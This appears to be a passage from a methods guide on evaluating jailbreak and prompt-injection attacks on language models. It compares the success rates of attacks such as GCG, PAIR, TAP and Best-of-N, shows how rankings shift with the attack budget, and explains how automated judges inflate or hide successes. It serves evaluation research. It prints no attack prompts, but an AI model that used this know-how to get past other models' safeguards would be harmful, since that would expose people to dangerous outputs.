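
Fixed prompts are a useful check on automated search because they take little effort to run. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen et al., 2026) compared 11 jailbreak methods on the same models. On one of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, Rainbow Teaming, a search driven by another language model, scored 0% after 100 calls per request, while eight fixed templates scored 83.5%. The 0% therefore reflects a failed search, as a PGD score would if random noise beat it on an image classifier.

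The rule that white-box attacks should beat black-box attacks is much less useful for text. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) compared GCG with randomly chosen templates and with PAIR, in which another language model rewrites the request. The table gives success rates after ten steps.

| Model | GCG (white-box) | PAIR (black-box) | Templates (black-box) |
|---|---|---|---|
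| Qwen2.5-7B | 73% | 97% | 94% |
| Qwen3-4B | 36% | 98% | 86% |
| Qwen3-4B with safety training | 67% | 75% | 83% |

With images, this order would suggest masked gradients. Here, the more likely explanation is that token gradients are a rough guide and GCG stopped far too soon. It tested 128 candidates at each of ten steps, or 1,280 in total. Nasr and colleagues give its usual setting as 500 steps with 512 queries each, which is 200 times as many. The short run also weakens the finding that safety training made Qwen3-4B more vulnerable to GCG. The run shows which model fails sooner, but a longer one might change the ranking.

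### Success against the number of attempts

For text, the closest thing to an accuracy–budget curve is a plot of the success rate against the number of attempts. If request $i$ succeeds with probability $p_i$ on each independent attempt, the success rate over $P$ requests after $N$ attempts is

$$\mathrm{ASR}(N) = 1 - \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}(1-p_i)^N$$

This curve can't fall, because a request that has succeeded stays counted. The monotonicity check is therefore useless here, as it was for image attacks that carried earlier successes forward. The evaluator can still check whether the curve has leveled off and compare the attacks at different points.

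The ranking of attacks often changes as the number of calls increases. He and colleagues tested two attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, TAP, which is a tree search over rewritten prompts, and Best-of-N, which resamples randomly altered copies of the request. TAP led by 60.5% to 43.5% after five calls, but Best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5% after 100. If only one of these comparisons had been published, the choice would have determined which attack appeared stronger.

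A flat curve may simply reflect the limits of the attack. An attack with eight fixed templates gains nothing from a ninth call, and a search driven by a language model can stall because that model is too weak. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* tested more than 500 pairs of attacker and target models and found that stronger models were better attackers, with success dropping sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. If a curve levels off, the evaluator should repeat the attack with a stronger attacker model.

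Curves can also stay flat for a while and then rise. The reinforcement-learning attack by Nasr and colleagues scored poorly on Data Sentinel at first, then found a few partly successful examples and improved quickly. A doubling test during the flat stretch would have stopped the attack too early.

A drop in new successes doesn't prove that the remaining requests are safe either. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that 247 of TAP's 477 successes against Fable 5 came at the first step. The study attributes the later slowdown to stable refusal behavior, but a mix of easy and hard requests could also produce one. If half the requests succeeded with probability 0.5 per attempt and half with probability 0.01, new successes would drop off quickly as the easy requests ran out, even though the chance of success per attempt on each hard request stayed the same.

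*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found that some requests succeeded on nearly every attempt while a long tail rarely did, and that the success curves were still rising after 100 attempts. This is a good reason to publish results per request, since an average doesn't show which requests are still unresolved.

### Predicting larger budgets

Several groups have tried to predict how these curves continue. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* fits success against the attacker's computation with an exponential curve that levels off. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) instead assumes that the success probabilities of different requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. A beta distribution cannot represent a group of requests that never succeed. *Depth, Not Breadth*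 added a separate group for these requests, but the model still fitted the paper's data badly.

In *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) found that success grows polynomially with the number of samples, but exponentially when the attacker also uses prompt injection. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) argues that having too few test requests can cause a switch to exponential behavior. After enough attempts, only the hardest request still matters, so the share of requests that the attack has not yet broken shrinks by a constant factor per attempt. In an experiment with 400 requests, the switch came later when the sample included more of them.

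Biroli's formula predicted the share of requests still unbroken after up to 10,000 attempts to within a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 to 2 for the beta model. But the formula used data from at most 100 altered versions of each request with 300 responses to each version, or up to 30,000 responses per request, which is more than the 10,000 attempts it was predicting. The result supports the shape of the curve, but evaluators can't yet use the formula to replace a large test with a small one.

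### Checks with no accepted counterpart

The unbounded check works for images because the attacker can always swap in a picture of another class. In a jailbreak, the model might refuse a harmful request however the attacker phrases it, so a success rate below 100% with unlimited text doesn't prove that the attack is broken. Jailbreaks also have no equivalent of the gray-picture bound.

Some prompt injections allow a partial substitute. If the attacker wants the model to send an email, the evaluator can act as the user, ask for the same email, and confirm that the system can send it. Nasr and colleagues had to exclude some tasks for the Protect AI detector because the detector removed the secret that the attacker was supposed to steal. This check shows that the goal is possible, but not that injected text can achieve it.

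It is also difficult to plant a jailbreak that is known to work. An evaluator could train a model to comply whenever a certain phrase appears, then see whether the attack finds it. But an arbitrary phrase might be far harder to find than a natural jailbreak, so a good attack could fail the test. Unlike the binarization test, this test has no established way to set the difficulty.

### When the judge is wrong

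With images, the evaluator knows the correct label and can count errors directly. Jailbreaks have no such label, so a judge has to decide whether each attack succeeded. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) measured how much the result depends on the judge. They compared three judges using 50 harmful requests, three small open-weight models and eight attacks. The first judge counted any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success, the second was a trained classifier, and the third was a language model that checked for refusals and scored how specific and convincing the answer was.

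| Test | Keywords | Classifier | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages, three models | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Fictional scenarios, three models | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Unchanged requests to Llama 2, one response | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Unchanged requests to Llama 2, 100 responses | 100% | 80% | 50% |

Translating requests into languages with little training data was the best of the eight attacks by the first two measures and the worst by the third. On one model, 31 of the 50 final responses only translated the request back into English, which contained no refusal but didn't help with the request.

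The last two rows show why the unattacked baseline needs as many attempts as the attack. Asking Llama 2 the same question 100 times gave a 50% success rate under the language-model judge. None of the eight attacks exceeded 30% on that model under the same judge, though they had far fewer responses. An informal manual review put the success rate for repeated asking at about 42%. Nobody had validated the judge for this setting, so its 50% isn't the true rate, but the review suggests that 50% is much closer to the true rate than 100% is.

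Repeated attempts make it more likely that a judge will report a false success. If the judge wrongly flags a fraction $f$ of harmless responses, independently each time, the chance of at least one false success in $K$ attempts is $1-(1-f)^K$, as with restarts. The table shows this chance for an attack that never works and a judge with a 1% false positive rate.

| Attempts per request | 1 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 400 | 800 |
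|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured success rate | 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% | 98% | almost 100% |

This curve looks healthy because it rises smoothly, approaches 100% and passes the doubling test at 400 attempts, yet none of the responses are harmful. False positives can also produce a false plateau. If the judge makes them on only 40% of requests, at a rate of 5% per response, the curve levels off at 40% and the attack appears to have converged. A judge that misses real successes can also produce a false plateau, but at a lower level. The fictional-scenario attack would appear to have converged at zero if successes were counted by the classifier.

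In Biroli's experiments, one judge, Granite Guardian, flagged 4.4% of responses as unsafe, and another, from the HarmBench benchmark, flagged 0.3%. In a blind human audit of one model's responses, only 14% of those Granite flagged were harmful, compared with 79% of those HarmBench flagged. The same formula fitted the success curves from both judges well, so a smooth, predictable curve is little evidence that the judge is right.

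*A Coin Flip for Safety* collected human labels for 6,642 responses that an automated judge had flagged as harmful. People judged 1,437 of them, or 22%, to be harmful (the paper mistakenly gives 22% as the share that were harmless). Four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced subset. They would probably be more accurate on all responses, because the sample left out the obvious refusals, but the success rate depends on the flagged ones. In one comparison, correcting for false positives moved Best-of-N from the highest success rate to the lowest. The 96.0% that He and colleagues report for Best-of-N also relies on an automated judge, which could wrongly flag any of up to 100 responses per request, so part of Best-of-N's lead over TAP may be judge error.

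Stopping at the first flagged response makes this worse, because a false alarm ends the attack before it can find a real success. If 22% of flags are correct and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one flag is correct rises from 22% with one flag to 71% with five. *A Coin Flip for Safety* therefore recommends collecting several flagged responses per request. Adding judges is less reliable, since the judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong.

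The judge that guides an attack shouldn't also score it, because the attack may exploit the judge's mistakes. On StruQ, the attack by Nasr and colleagues raised its score by repeating a string many times, which made the model likely to echo the string but wasn't evidence about the defense's strength. For this reason, the researchers checked all their successful attacks by hand.

An evaluator can also measure false successes directly. People label a sample of responses from the same model and attack as harmful or harmless, including some that the judge didn't flag. The evaluator then draws groups of responses labeled harmless, each as large as the number of attempts per request, and counts how often the judge flags at least one response in a group. If that happens in 40% of groups, a measured success rate of 40% is no evidence that the attack works.
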